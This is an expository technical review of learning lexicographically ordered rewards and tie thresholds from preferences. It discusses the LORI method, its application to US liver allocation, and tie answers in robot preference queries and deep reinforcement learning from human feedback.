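Tversky knew the objectives and their order in advance, but an analyst usually has only a list of choices. In *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) introduce LORI (lexicographically-ordered reward inference), a method that aims to learn both the objectives and their order from such a list.

LORI gives each option several rewards, one for each objective, in order of priority. For objective i, let dᵢ be A's reward minus B's, εᵢ the threshold and αᵢ the consistency parameter. The method first compares the options on each objective separately:

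P(A significantly better) = σ(αᵢ(dᵢ − εᵢ))

P(A significantly worse) = σ(αᵢ(−dᵢ − εᵢ))

P(no significant difference) = 1 − P(A significantly better) − P(A significantly worse)

This is the Rao–Kupper model, applied once per objective. What is new is the use of the third probability. With two objectives,

P(A chosen) = P(better on 1) + P(no difference on 1) × P(better on 2).

A third objective adds another term, equal to the probability of no significant difference on either of the first two objectives multiplied by the probability that A is better on the third. Each further objective adds a term in the same way.

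If ε₁ = 0, there are no ties on the first objective, so the second objective and any below it have no influence and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry on the first reward.

The second objective can have less influence than the word "lexicographic" suggests. Two options with exactly equal first rewards count as tied with probability (e^(αε) − 1)/(e^(αε) + 1). When αε = 1, this is only 46%, so noise in the first objective decides more than half of such comparisons and the second objective plays no part in them. When αε = 5, the probability of a tie is about 99%. The rule becomes strictly lexicographic in the limit where ε shrinks to zero and α grows fast enough that αε also grows without bound.

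The noise also makes the handover gradual. Suppose that each 1/24 added to the chance of winning is worth 1.3 on the first objective, with ε₁ = 3.5, and each 25 cents added to the prize is worth 2 on the second, with ε₂ = 0 and both α's at 1. These hand-picked values come close to the choices of Tversky's first participant:

| Steps between the gambles | Larger prize chosen, participant | Larger prize chosen, LORI model |
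|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 79% |
| 2 | 65% | 70% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 15% |

This fit shows that a gradual decline is compatible with a threshold as long as the judge's perception is noisy, so the evidence that Ranyard and colleagues found against sharp switching does not count directly against LORI. The fit does not show that the participant used such a rule, because three adjustable numbers can be expected to fit four percentages fairly well.

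### A cycle that needs a correction

Could a single reward function do the same job? For strict lexicographic preferences over pairs of real numbers, it is a well-known result that no single function can. To extend the point to noisy preferences, Hüyük and colleagues give an example with two objectives, α = 1 and ε = 1 for both, and three options:

x = (−0.6, 2), x′ = (0, 0), x″ = (0.6, −2).

They state that x beats x′, x′ beats x″, and x″ beats x, each with probability above one half. A threshold on a single reward cannot produce this cycle, only the milder pattern of the coffee cups.

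The formulas as printed do not quite give the stated result. Comparing x with x′, the first difference is −0.6. The probability that x is better on the first objective is σ(−1.6) = 0.168, the probability that it is worse is σ(−0.4) = 0.401, and 0.431 remains. On the second objective, the difference is 2, so x is better with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and worse with probability σ(−3) = 0.047. Then

P(x beats x′) = 0.168 + 0.431 × 0.731 = 0.483,

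P(x′ beats x) = 0.401 + 0.431 × 0.047 = 0.422.

The two probabilities add up to 0.905. The missing 0.095 is the probability that the options tie on both objectives, and the printed model doesn't assign it to either option. If judges split these ties evenly, x beats x′ with probability 0.531. The comparison of x′ with x″ has the same reward differences, so it gives the same result. For x″ against x, the printed formula gives 0.552, which rises to 0.559 with the split.

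The cycle remains if judges must name a winner and guess when everything is tied. It also remains without splitting ties if "beats" means only that one option is more likely to win than the other. A single reward cannot reproduce the cycle under either reading, because the option with the higher reward would always be ahead. The correction is small here, but the same leftover probability causes a larger problem when LORI estimates its thresholds.

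### Fitting the rewards and the thresholds together

LORI starts from a record of how often each option beat every other. As with the simpler models, each recorded choice of A over B adds a penalty of −log P(A chosen). The formula is smooth in every reward, threshold and α, so gradient descent can lower the total penalty by adjusting them all slightly at each step. Hüyük and colleagues fix each α at 1 in their experiments, as is usual. The computation grows with the square of the number of objectives.

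Earlier methods for learning lexicographic preferences needed a list of the relevant attributes and learned only their order. LORI also learns the reward functions themselves. Any reward function can take any place in the order, so the fit also determines their priorities. The trade-off for this flexibility is that LORI has no guarantee like Hunter's for the Rao–Kupper model, so gradient descent may converge to a suboptimal solution.

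Win-or-lose labels can reveal the first threshold because the second objective decides the ties on the first. Suppose that d and ε are both 0.693 on the first objective, as in the earlier example, so that A is better in 50% of comparisons, worse in 20% and not significantly different in 30%. If A is far better on the second objective, it wins all the ties and judges choose it 80% of the time. If A is far worse, it wins none of them and judges choose it 50% of the time. The gap of 30 percentage points equals the tie probability. Without a threshold, judges would choose A 67% of the time in both cases.

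If the second objective is known, about 40 comparisons of each kind are enough to detect that gap reliably. With one reward function, detecting a threshold of the same size from forced choices took around 100,000 comparisons and exact knowledge of the noise. A second objective makes the threshold much easier to detect because ties that forced choices would otherwise hide are decided by a different reward.

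During fitting, raising ε₁ reduces the penalty when judges choose an option that is clearly better on the second objective, and lowering ε₁ reduces it when they choose one that is clearly worse.

The estimate can be unreliable for two reasons. First, choices also depend on the second reward if they follow a weighted sum of the objectives. In a weighted sum, a large enough advantage on the second objective can outweigh any disadvantage on the first. In LORI, A still wins the 50% of comparisons in which it is significantly better on the first objective, however bad it is on the second. Only data with large differences on the second objective can distinguish LORI from a weighted sum. Second, the objectives may change together. In Tversky's gambles, every increase in the chance of winning came with a fixed drop in the prize, so the choices show little about how either would count on its own.

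Unlike the earlier thresholds, the last one creates ties that no further objective receives. The printed likelihood therefore always falls as this threshold rises, and the best estimate is always zero. The same is true of the Rao–Kupper model without tie labels, which is LORI with one objective. In the comparison of x with x′, for example, lowering ε₂ from 1 to 0 raises the probability that x wins from 0.483 to 0.547 and the probability that x′ wins from 0.422 to 0.453, so the recorded choice becomes more probable whether the judges chose x or x′.

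Any positive estimate of the last threshold therefore needs an explanation. LORI's fitting procedure starts every threshold at 1, changes it in small steps and stops when the penalty no longer improves, which could leave the last threshold above zero. This cannot fully explain the fit to liver-transplant data, where the last threshold is 1.88, because a procedure that can only lower the threshold from 1 could not reach that value. The program may have split the leftover ties between the two options, although the printed likelihood does not. Even with such a split, the estimate would be as ambiguous as it was with one reward.

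### A simulated cancer clinic

To test LORI on data with known answers, Hüyük and colleagues simulated cancer patients. A clinician gives or withholds chemotherapy at each of 20 time steps. Treatment shrinks the tumour but also lowers the white blood cell count, which drifts towards 8 without treatment and towards about 2.2 under constant treatment. The first objective is to keep the average cell count at 5 or more, and its reward stops rising at 5. The second is to keep the average tumour volume small. The simulated clinicians follow the best policy half the time and act at random the other half.

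The researchers generated 1,000 treatment histories and drew 1,000 pairs of them for a simulated expert to judge. The expert followed LORI's model with both thresholds at 0.1 and broke any remaining ties at random. Two histories with average cell counts above 5 have equal rewards on the first objective, but the expert passed only 80% of such pairs on to the second objective and decided the rest by chance, so even a perfect model would get about a tenth of these pairs wrong.

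LORI, with two objectives, was compared with two methods that learn a single reward. T-REX fits the reward using the Bradley–Terry formula, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers it from the clinicians' actions instead of the expert's preferences. The rewards from each method were then used to train a treatment policy. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Correct predictions of new preferences | Policy preferred to the clinicians' |
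|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 88.1% ± 0.95 | 65.6% ± 1.1 |
| T-REX | 89.1% ± 0.61 | 65.7% ± 1.2 |
| LORI | 92.4% ± 2.71 | 71.5% ± 3.8 |
| Optimal policy | – | 75.1% ± 1.3 |

LORI did best among the learned rewards, but its results varied much more from run to run. In direct comparisons, its policy beat T-REX's 68.9% of the time (±15 percentage points), and the optimal policy beat LORI's 62.0% of the time (±16). The paper doesn't say whether these error bars are standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard errors, LORI's lead over T-REX could well be chance. If they are standard deviations over five runs, the evidence is stronger but still borderline.

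A control experiment replaced the expert's two objectives with a single weighted sum, with weights of 0.8 for cell count and −0.2 for tumour volume. LORI still fitted two objectives. It predicted 96.9% of new preferences correctly, against 97.0% for T-REX, so the unnecessary second objective barely reduced accuracy.

The policies in this control are harder to explain. LORI's policy beat the clinicians' 79.0% of the time, against 72.8% for T-REX's, although the two methods had predicted preferences equally well. LORI's policy even beat the supposedly optimal one slightly more often than it lost to it. Hüyük and colleagues regard LORI's good performance as expected, because a model with two objectives includes every model with one. But a more general model cannot improve on the true reward. LORI's lead of 6.2 percentage points over T-REX must have another source, perhaps the policy training,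 for which LORI used an algorithm designed for ordered objectives. LORI led T-REX by 5.8 points in the main experiment, and it would be unwise to credit that lead to better rewards when a similar one appeared without them.

The gain in prediction is better evidence because it disappears in the control, as it should. But the comparison doesn't show what produced the gain, because LORI and T-REX differed in several ways. LORI had a threshold and a second objective, and T-REX had neither. LORI's reward functions could also level off at a learned maximum, as the true reward for the cell count does, while T-REX's were straight lines. A single reward with a cap, or two capped rewards combined by weights, might have closed part of the gap, but the paper tests neither. Setting ε₁ to zero would not separate the effect of the threshold from that of the second objective, because it switches off the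 second objective as well.

The simulation could also have shown whether LORI recovers the true thresholds. With α fixed at 1, the expert's threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a value of about 2.2. Hüyük and colleagues report the average error in predicted probabilities, which is 0.103 for LORI, about half of T-REX's 0.214, but they don't report the thresholds LORI estimated. Accurate predictions are weaker evidence that LORI recovered the thresholds, since different thresholds can produce similar predictions when the rewards also change.

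### How many objectives can choices reveal?

A lower objective matters only when the options tie on every higher one, so Hüyük and colleagues argue that a few objectives will usually be enough. They tested this with a simulated agent that had ten objectives. Each option was a list of ten random numbers, and each objective was a different weighted average of them. They fitted LORI to 10,000 comparisons, using every number of objectives from one to ten.

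The prediction error fell sharply as the number of objectives rose from one to three, then more slowly up to seven. Adding the last three objectives did not reduce it further. This agent passed most of its decisions to the next objective because a typical difference between two options on one objective was about 0.3, while half of the thresholds were above 0.67. For agents with smaller thresholds, fewer than seven objectives would probably be enough.

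The agent had eighth, ninth and tenth objectives, but 10,000 choices contained too little evidence of them to make them worth modelling. Leaving them out simplifies prediction, but the resulting model doesn't cover everything the agent cares about. Learning about these three objectives would require picking pairs that tie on the first seven.

The order of the objectives can differ from person to person. In another simulation, the patient's age determined whether tumour size or white cell count came first, and the order switched at age 40. LORI estimated where the switch happened and how abrupt it was. The researchers had supplied the form of the switch, so the simulation tests whether LORI can locate a change of priorities, not whether it can discover one unaided.

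### Ordered objectives since LORI

Hüyük and colleagues described LORI as the first method, to their knowledge, that learns general ordered rewards from preferences alone. Research from 2025 and 2026 uses parts of its design. In language-model training, developers have set the order by hand, putting harmlessness before helpfulness. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) includes a simple version as a baseline. When only one of two answers is harmless, it counts as preferred, and when both are harmless, the more helpful one does. A DPO model then trains on the combined labels as if they expressed a single preference.

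*SPA* (2025) formulates an optimisation problem in which the model should be as helpful as possible while its harmlessness stays at the best achievable level or an acceptable one. Fully optimising one goal before starting on the other is not feasible for a language model, so SPA approximates the solution by constructing preference pairs that follow this order of priority.

Both methods use a cut-off on the quality of an answer, whereas LORI's threshold applies to the difference between two answers. A fixed cut-off avoids Tversky's cycles because it ranks every harmless answer above the others, and helpfulness can then rank the harmless ones without contradiction. But it treats two nearly identical answers completely differently if they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. A threshold on differences always counts nearly identical answers as equal, but it makes cycles possible. *Lexicographic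 Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead allows a policy to fall slightly short of the best achievable result on one objective for the sake of the next.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives conditions under which preferences over sequences of events call for two rewards in lexicographic order instead of a single reward. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) studies how people choose from larger sets of options. In its model, a first utility and a threshold narrow the set, and a second utility then determines the probability of choosing each remaining option by a logistic rule. The threshold may depend on which options are available. LORI could not represent someone who becomes less discriminating as the choice gets harder, because its thresholds are the same for every pair.

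Other recent methods use only one of LORI's two components. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns thresholds together with a single reward from graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better". Gradient descent can make these thresholds arbitrarily large, so the method penalizes their size. LORI's last threshold instead tends to shrink towards zero.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses several objectives, but without thresholds. It learns a separate reward for each value from comparisons on that value alone, then combines the rewards with weights. Separate comparisons would help LORI too, because if judges said which option was better on each objective, and could answer "about equal", an analyst could estimate every threshold directly, including the last.

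It is still unsettled whether thresholds are the right way to describe such choices. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) includes simulated people who follow Tversky's rule with a threshold of 0.2 and choose at random if no difference exceeds it. *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (2026) proposes an alternative in which people accept moderate trade-offs but reject an option that gives up too much on one quality for its gains on the others, with an adjustable parameter setting the limit. Both this model and LORI can explain why a large advantage on one quality sometimes doesn't make up for a loss on another, but only LORI's explanation relies on a fixed order of priorities.

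## What the thresholds say about liver allocation

Hüyük and colleagues also applied LORI to real decisions about who received donated livers in the United States. Whenever a liver went to one patient, they counted that patient as preferred to everyone else waiting. Because nobody in this system compared two patients and said which they preferred, the estimated thresholds are difficult to interpret.

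The data cover 3,942 livers, 4,070 patients who were on the waiting list during 2019, and 2,450,718 comparisons, or about 622 per liver. If no patient received more than one of these livers, all but 128 patients received one, and most comparisons would be between someone who received a liver and someone who received one later. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* reports that 1,202 people died waiting in 2019, but few of them would then appear in the data.

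### Need and benefit in days

Hüyük and colleagues described each pairing of a patient with a liver by two numbers, need and benefit, using a method from the UK's allocation system. One statistical model predicts how many days the patient would survive without a transplant, based on age, sex and four blood measurements. Another predicts survival after receiving that liver, based on a longer list of facts about the patient and the donor. Need is the first prediction with a minus sign, so it is higher for patients who would die sooner without a transplant. Benefit is the second prediction minus the first.

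Suppose patient A would live 60 days without a transplant and 1,500 with one, while patient B would live 160 days without one and 1,900 with one. A's need is greater by 100 days, and B's benefit is greater by 300 days (1,740 against 1,440). B would outlive A by 400 days if both received transplants, but the benefit gap is 100 days smaller because A's shorter survival without a transplant increases A's benefit as well as A's need.

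### A constant exchange rate or a limit

T-REX, the method that learns a single reward, produced

r = 0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need.

One extra day of need is therefore worth 0.0137/0.0086, or about 1.6, extra days of benefit, however large the differences are. LORI produced two rewards:

r₁ = 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need, with ε₁ = 0.8944

r₂ = 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need, with ε₂ = 1.8830.

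The first reward depends almost entirely on need, and the second almost entirely on benefit. Dividing each threshold by the weight on its reward's main feature removes the reward's arbitrary scale. The first threshold is then 0.8944/0.0139, or about 64 days of need, and the second is 1.8830/0.0562, or about 34 days of benefit.

Once the gap in need exceeds about 64 days, the sicker patient's need counts as significantly greater in more than half of comparisons. A larger benefit for the other patient can decide only the comparisons where need is tied, so it can no longer change which patient the majority favors.

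T-REX's reward gives A a 23% chance of being preferred to B, because 300 days of benefit outweigh 100 days of need. LORI's rewards give A a 61% chance.

The fitted weights also show how much more benefit the less needy patient must have for the two to be equally likely to receive the liver:

| Gap in need | Extra benefit required, T-REX | Extra benefit required, LORI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 48 days | 30 days |
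| 50 days | 80 days | 52 days |
| 60 days | 96 days | 75 days |
| 65 days | 104 days | about 130 days |
| 70 days | 112 days | about 790 days |

For gaps in need of up to 60 days, LORI requires less extra benefit to compensate than T-REX does. Soon after that, the required benefit rises sharply. It stays finite only because the first reward includes a tiny weight on benefit. The paper gives that weight to one significant figure, so the last two entries in LORI's column are rough. Hüyük and colleagues describe compensation as almost impossible above 65 days.

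### The limit is soft

In the fitted model, with α = 1, two patients with exactly the same need tie on need only 42% of the time, and random error determines the other 58% of comparisons. The 64-day threshold therefore doesn't mean that the system consistently treats patients as equally needy when their predicted survival differs by less than that.

The probability of a tie also falls slowly as the gap grows. It is still 36% at 64 days and 11% at 200 days. If the errors are read as misjudgements of need, their standard deviation is about 130 days, twice the threshold.

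So "cannot be outweighed" holds only in most cases. If the other patient has a much larger benefit, a patient with 65 more days of need receives the liver only about half the time, and one with 100 more days receives it about 62% of the time. The softness also limits the effect of benefit. Between two patients with equal need, LORI gives the one with the greater benefit at most about a 71% chance, unless the benefit gap is enormous. T-REX gives that patient an 85% chance when the gap is 200 days, rising towards 100% as the gap grows. Pairs with similar need and very different benefits would therefore be a good way to compare the two models.

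### The rules in 2019

The federal regulations that govern liver allocation require priority rankings to be "ordered from most to least medically urgent" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Allocation of organs*). They also require allocation policies to seek the best use of donated organs and to preserve a transplant programme's right to decline an offer.

The MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) measured urgency and reflects the probability of death within three months. OPTN/UNOS's *Revisions to National Liver Review Board Policies* (2019) gives the formula, which combines creatinine, bilirubin, sodium and a measure of blood clotting into a whole number no higher than 40. Hüyük and colleagues used the same four blood measurements to predict survival without a transplant. Their "need" is therefore close to the MELD score expressed in days, so it is unsurprising that LORI put it first.

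The rulebook in force on 4 December 2019, from OPTN (2019), the US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, shows how a computer ranked the candidates for a liver from an adult donor. The country had 58 local service areas grouped into 11 regions. The order was, in outline:

1. the most urgent patients in the region, including adults expected to live less than a week without a transplant
2. patients with a score of 40 in the local area, then those with 40 in the wider region, then 39 locally, 39 regionally, and so on down to 35
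3. all other local patients with a score of at least 15
4. all other patients in the region with a score of at least 15
5. the most urgent patients elsewhere in the country, and then everyone else.

Within a group, the higher score came first. If scores were equal, the computer compared blood types, and then waiting times.

This rule is also lexicographic, but it differs from LORI's. A one-point difference in MELD score decided between two patients in the same group, and the next criterion was blood type. The ranking didn't use predicted survival after a transplant, which was considered only in exceptional cases, such as when a programme requested a higher score than the formula gave and had to explain why the patient's potential benefit was comparable to that of others with that score.

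Location could also override need, so a local patient with a score of 15 ranked above a patient elsewhere in the region with a score of 34. Hüyük and colleagues say they compared each recipient with every other patient waiting at the time, and they mention no adjustment for location or blood type. If they made none, cases like this appear in their data as preferences for the healthier patient, even though the rule did not compare how much the two patients would benefit.

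### Refusals can look like a threshold

It seems reasonable to Hüyük and colleagues that need is the first objective and benefit the second, because this order matches the allocation procedure. The system offers a liver on the basis of need, and clinicians may then refuse it in the hope of a later offer that would benefit their patient more.

Refusals are common enough to matter. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* cites a US study by Goldberg and colleagues in which clinicians accepted 8,882 of 23,740 livers, or 37.4%, for the first-ranked candidate. According to *Declined Organs for Liver Transplantation*, 84% of US candidates who died waiting or became too sick for a transplant had received at least one offer. Clinicians had most often refused because of the donor's age or the organ's quality.

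A clinician who refuses a liver is comparing it with one the same patient might be offered later. The clinician doesn't need to know who is next on the list, or to think that person's need is about the same. The liver goes to the next candidate who accepts it, however much the two patients' needs differ.

On a long waiting list, the next candidate is usually almost as sick as the one before. When an offer is refused, the liver would therefore usually go to a patient with only slightly less need. A threshold on need predicts the same pattern, so the fitted model could show a threshold even if nobody had decided that 64 days was too little to matter.

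The explanation based on benefit is also incomplete. Each comparison involves two patients and the same liver, so a poor organ lowers both patients' predicted survival. When clinicians refuse a liver because the donor was old, the difference in benefit between the two patients may do little to explain the refusal.

Exceptions to the score add further noise. Many patients with liver cancer had scores set by a special rule instead of their blood tests. An adult who kept this exception for long enough received a score three points below the median for recent transplants in the area. The survival models did not include cancer, so such a patient could appear to have little need and still receive a liver ahead of someone who appeared to need it much more.

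A threshold in days also fits the official rule badly, because that rule made its finest distinctions among the sickest patients, one point at a time. Suppose two patients would live 10 and 60 days without a transplant. The 50-day gap is below LORI's threshold, so a large enough benefit can favour the second patient. If they would instead live 500 and 600 days, the gap exceeds the threshold, although neither is in immediate danger.

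The priority on need expresses a value judgement, since the regulations require it. The figure of 64 days does not come from the regulations and is best read as a summary of how often less needy patients received livers in these data, under the assumptions of LORI's model.

### How well do the models fit?

The paper doesn't support the threshold well enough, even as a summary. Hüyük and colleagues report how accurately LORI predicts new choices in the cancer simulation, but not in the liver data. They also don't compare how well LORI and T-REX fit the liver allocation choices, so they provide no direct evidence that the ordered rewards describe those choices better than a constant exchange rate does.

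They also don't give margins of error for the weights or thresholds. With almost 2.5 million comparisons, the usual formulas would make the margins look tiny, but the comparisons come from 3,942 allocations, and the roughly 622 comparisons for each liver all share one recipient. A fair test of prediction would keep all the comparisons for each liver together, so that no allocation appeared in both the training and the test data.

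The first threshold finished at 0.89, close to its starting value of 1. This may be a coincidence, because the weight on benefit in the same reward fell from 1 to 0.0001, which suggests that the program ran long enough for the threshold to move too. Fitting the model again from several starting values would show whether the result depends on where the threshold starts. Because the program required every weight to be positive, the near-zero weight on benefit could mean either that benefit is irrelevant to the first objective or that a negative weight would have fitted better.

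The second threshold is even less reliable because it is LORI's last, and the likelihood as printed would push the last threshold to zero. For two patients with identical need and benefit, the fitted formula gives a 31% chance that neither is chosen, although one of them always received the liver. Hüyük and colleagues interpret the area around this point as a region of indifference, where choices are mostly random. The 34-day benefit threshold is therefore hard to interpret, and it also affects the table of exchange rates. If it were zero and nothing else changed, the extra benefit required for a 30-day gap in need would fall from 30 days to 16, but the 64-day limit would not change.

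### Telling a priority from a procedure

US lung allocation could provide a control. In 2019, OPTN grouped lung candidates aged 12 and over by location and blood type, then ranked them within each group by a score that added need and benefit. Both were measured in days of survival over one year and weighted equally, so a day of need counted as much as a day of benefit, with no threshold. As with livers, clinicians could refuse lungs. If LORI found a large threshold on need in the lung data, the cause would have to be something other than the official priorities, such as refusals or location.

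Changes to the liver rules offer another way to test whether the estimate of 64 days reflects a stable judgement about how much need matters. *OPTN/SRTR 2019 Annual Data Report* (2021) records that a new system based on distance from the donor hospital ran for one week in May 2019 before the old boundaries returned. Transplant Living reports that a court ruling in January 2020 cleared the way for the new system, which took effect on 4 February. Patients were still ranked by medical urgency, but circles of 150, 250 and 500 nautical miles replaced the local areas and regions. If the judgement was stable, the estimate should have changed little after that date. A large shift would suggest that the old boundaries were part of the explanation. *Exploring Disease-Specific Waitlist Outcomes in Simultaneous Liver-Kidney Transplantation* notes a further change in July 2023, when a revised MELD score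 added albumin and female sex. Analysts repeating the test on later data would also have to update the measure of need.

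## Robots that accept "about equal" as an answer

Unlike analysts of a transplant waiting list, researchers who teach robots write the questions themselves, so they can offer "about equal" as an answer and choose which pairs to ask about. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) did both in *Asking Easy Questions*. Their robot shows a person two trajectories, or complete ways of carrying out a task, and the person picks the better one or answers "About Equal".

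### The minimum perceivable difference

The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features, and the robot has to learn the weights. In a driving task, for example, the features measure the car's speed, its heading, its distance from another car and how well it keeps to its lane.

The choice model is Rao and Kupper's: a trajectory wins with probability σ(d − ε), and "About Equal" takes the remaining probability.

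Bıyık and colleagues call ε the minimum perceivable difference, an idea they take from Krishnan's 1977 econometric work on thresholds of indifference. In their main simulations they set ε to 1 by hand, so two equally good trajectories tie 46% of the time. That threshold is large for these tasks. They scale each feature to a variance of one and the weight vector to a length of one, so if the features are uncorrelated, two random trajectories typically differ in reward by about 1.4, and roughly half of all random pairs fall within the threshold.

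In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues had the robot learn the threshold ε together with the weights. They simulated 100 users, each with a different threshold between 0 and 2, and told the robot only that the threshold was not negative. The robot learned faster when it was given the threshold, but even when it wasn't, questions with an "About Equal" option worked better than forced choices. They never calibrated ε on answers from people.

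### Choosing questions that people can answer

After each answer, the robot updates its beliefs about the weights and chooses the next pair to show. A popular earlier rule, volume removal, picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate weights. In practice, it favours pairs for which the robot's current beliefs make every answer equally likely.

Suppose the robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems possible. With volume removal, the robot may ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would cut the range in half, but nobody can give one reliably. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 also splits the range at 5 and is much easier to make.

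Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal with forced choices gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories, although comparing them yields no information. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, adds that the method works in practice because the search usually stops at a local optimum before it finds such a pair.

Information gain corrects this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty:

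information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the weights.

The two terms are equal for identical trajectories, so the gain is zero. The gain is high when the robot cannot predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

Take a robot with two equally plausible sets of weights. They disagree about which trajectory is better, and the reward difference d is either positive or negative by the same amount. With ε = 1 whenever "About Equal" is available, the two rules score three pairs as follows (information gain is in bits):

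| Reward difference | Volume removal, forced choice | Information gain, forced choice | Volume removal, with "About Equal" | Information gain, with "About Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| +0.1 or −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.64 | 0.002 |
| +3 or −3 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

With forced choices, volume removal gives all three pairs the same score. With the extra answer, it ranks the useful pair last. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the "About Equal" option stops identical pairs from being the best possible question. This is true at ε = 1, where the identical pair scores close to but below the three-answer maximum of 0.67. At ε = 0.693, however, all three answers are equally likely for that pair, so it reaches the maximum again. Adding a tie option therefore doesn't repair volume removal in general. Information gain gives identical pairs a score of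 zero at any threshold.

An "About Equal" answer can still be very informative when the trajectories differ. If one car drives faster and the other keeps further from traffic, a tie shows roughly how much speed the person would give up for the extra distance. A forced choice between the same two trajectories shows only whether the person values the extra speed more than the extra distance.

### Simulated users and real ones

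Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear dynamical system, the driving task (Driver), a robot that tosses an object into baskets (Tosser), and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for an object among obstacles. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of true weights and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks, with or without the tie option. Offering "About Equal" as an answer also consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

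Bıyık and colleagues tested whether "About Equal" answers help a robot learn, beyond reducing wrong answers by sparing users from having to guess. They simulated another 100 users who could give that answer, and compared a robot that learned from the "About Equal" answers with one that discarded them. Using the answers improved learning in Driver, Tosser and Fetch under both ways of choosing questions, but made very little difference in the linear system. The ties therefore carried useful information in three of the four tasks, at least when users' behavior exactly matched the robot's model.

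The study with people did not offer "about equal" as an answer, so participants had to pick a winner every time. Fifteen people worked with Driver and Tosser, and 12 with a real Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions per task in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, without knowing which was which. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer information-gain pairs that they could not tell apart, and this difference was significant in Driver and Tosser. At the end, participants in those two tasks compared a trajectory optimised for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

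These results support choosing questions by information gain, but they do not show that people would use "About Equal" as the model predicts. The reports of indistinguishable pairs do not directly show this either, because the model applies ε to the difference in reward, not to how different the movements look. Two trajectories can look quite different and still seem equally good.

The software library in *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) supports "About Equal" questions and lets researchers either fix the parameters of the human model or learn them. But forced choice remains in use. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot chooses questions by information gain, using the Bradley–Terry model. It also tells people which features it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on those. Under the paper's model, comparing two trajectories that match on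 those features yields no information, yet the person must still name a winner.

### Half a win for each clip

A weighted sum of a few features is too simple a reward function for many tasks, so deep reinforcement learning from preferences uses a neural network instead. It trains an agent on that reward while new comparisons keep arriving. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. The contractors used the left and right arrow keys to pick a clip, the up key for "tie" and the down key for "can't tell".

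A win gets the label 1, and a tie gets 0.5 for each clip. The tie adds a penalty of

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

which is smallest when the two rewards are exactly equal. This is the old shortcut of counting a tie as half a win for each side. It includes no threshold, so training treats a tie as evidence that d is zero rather than that d is small. Christiano and colleagues drop the "can't tell" answers, which is sensible because a confusing clip says nothing about d.

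The contractors' instructions include a threshold for ties, but the reward model has none and fits a single reward to their answers. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, contractors should first prefer the clip in which the robot moves further to the right. If the clips are "roughly tied" on that, they should prefer the one in which the robot is higher. This rule is Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, with each contractor deciding what "roughly" means.

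Christiano and colleagues also used a simulated judge that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. It declares a tie only when the rewards are identical, which happens fairly often in Atari games because neither clip may contain any points. The researchers say ties still give the network significant information as long as they are not too common, but they did not test this separately.

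Later papers handle the 0.5 label differently. *SENIOR* (2025) describes it as the label for incomparable clips, which Christiano and colleagues discard. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) keeps it for pairs that people consider equivalent, but gives those pairs their own weight in the training loss.

*RENEW* (2026) presents a method that learns to predict how an environment will behave, and compares dropping ties with labelling them 0.5. The simulated judge declares a tie only when two predictions have exactly the same error. On the puzzle game Sokoban, labelling ties 0.5 instead of dropping them reduced the final error of a simple baseline from 0.115 to 0.086, but raised that of the RENEW method from 0.078 to 0.085. Results across three environments showed no consistent pattern, and most differences were within the confidence intervals. However, the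 comparison covers only the extreme case of a zero threshold.

### A simulated teacher with a threshold

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced simulated teachers with various human-like flaws, because testing every new algorithm on people would take too long. Its "Equal" teacher compares the true rewards of two clips. It reports a tie when they differ by less than a threshold and otherwise always picks the better clip. In this report's terms, it has a positive ε and an unlimited α.

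The threshold, ε, is 10% of what an average clip of the agent's current behaviour earns. Suppose the agent earns 600 over an episode of 1,000 steps and each clip lasts 50 steps. An average clip earns 30, so ε is 3. Earlier in training, when the same agent earned 20 per episode, ε was 0.1. Two clips whose rewards differ by 1 would have produced a clear preference then, but would count as a tie now. This adjustment makes the teacher usable across tasks with very different reward scales, but the labels don't all use the same threshold.

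Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. On Quadruped, a difficult task with a four-legged walker, the Equal teacher was more useful than a perfect teacher that never declared a tie. This may be because the perfect teacher's labels include wins by tiny margins, which Bradley–Terry training treats just like wins by large ones. A teacher that skipped pairs in which both clips were poor also beat the perfect teacher, so part of the gain may come from removing unhelpful labels rather than from learning from ties.

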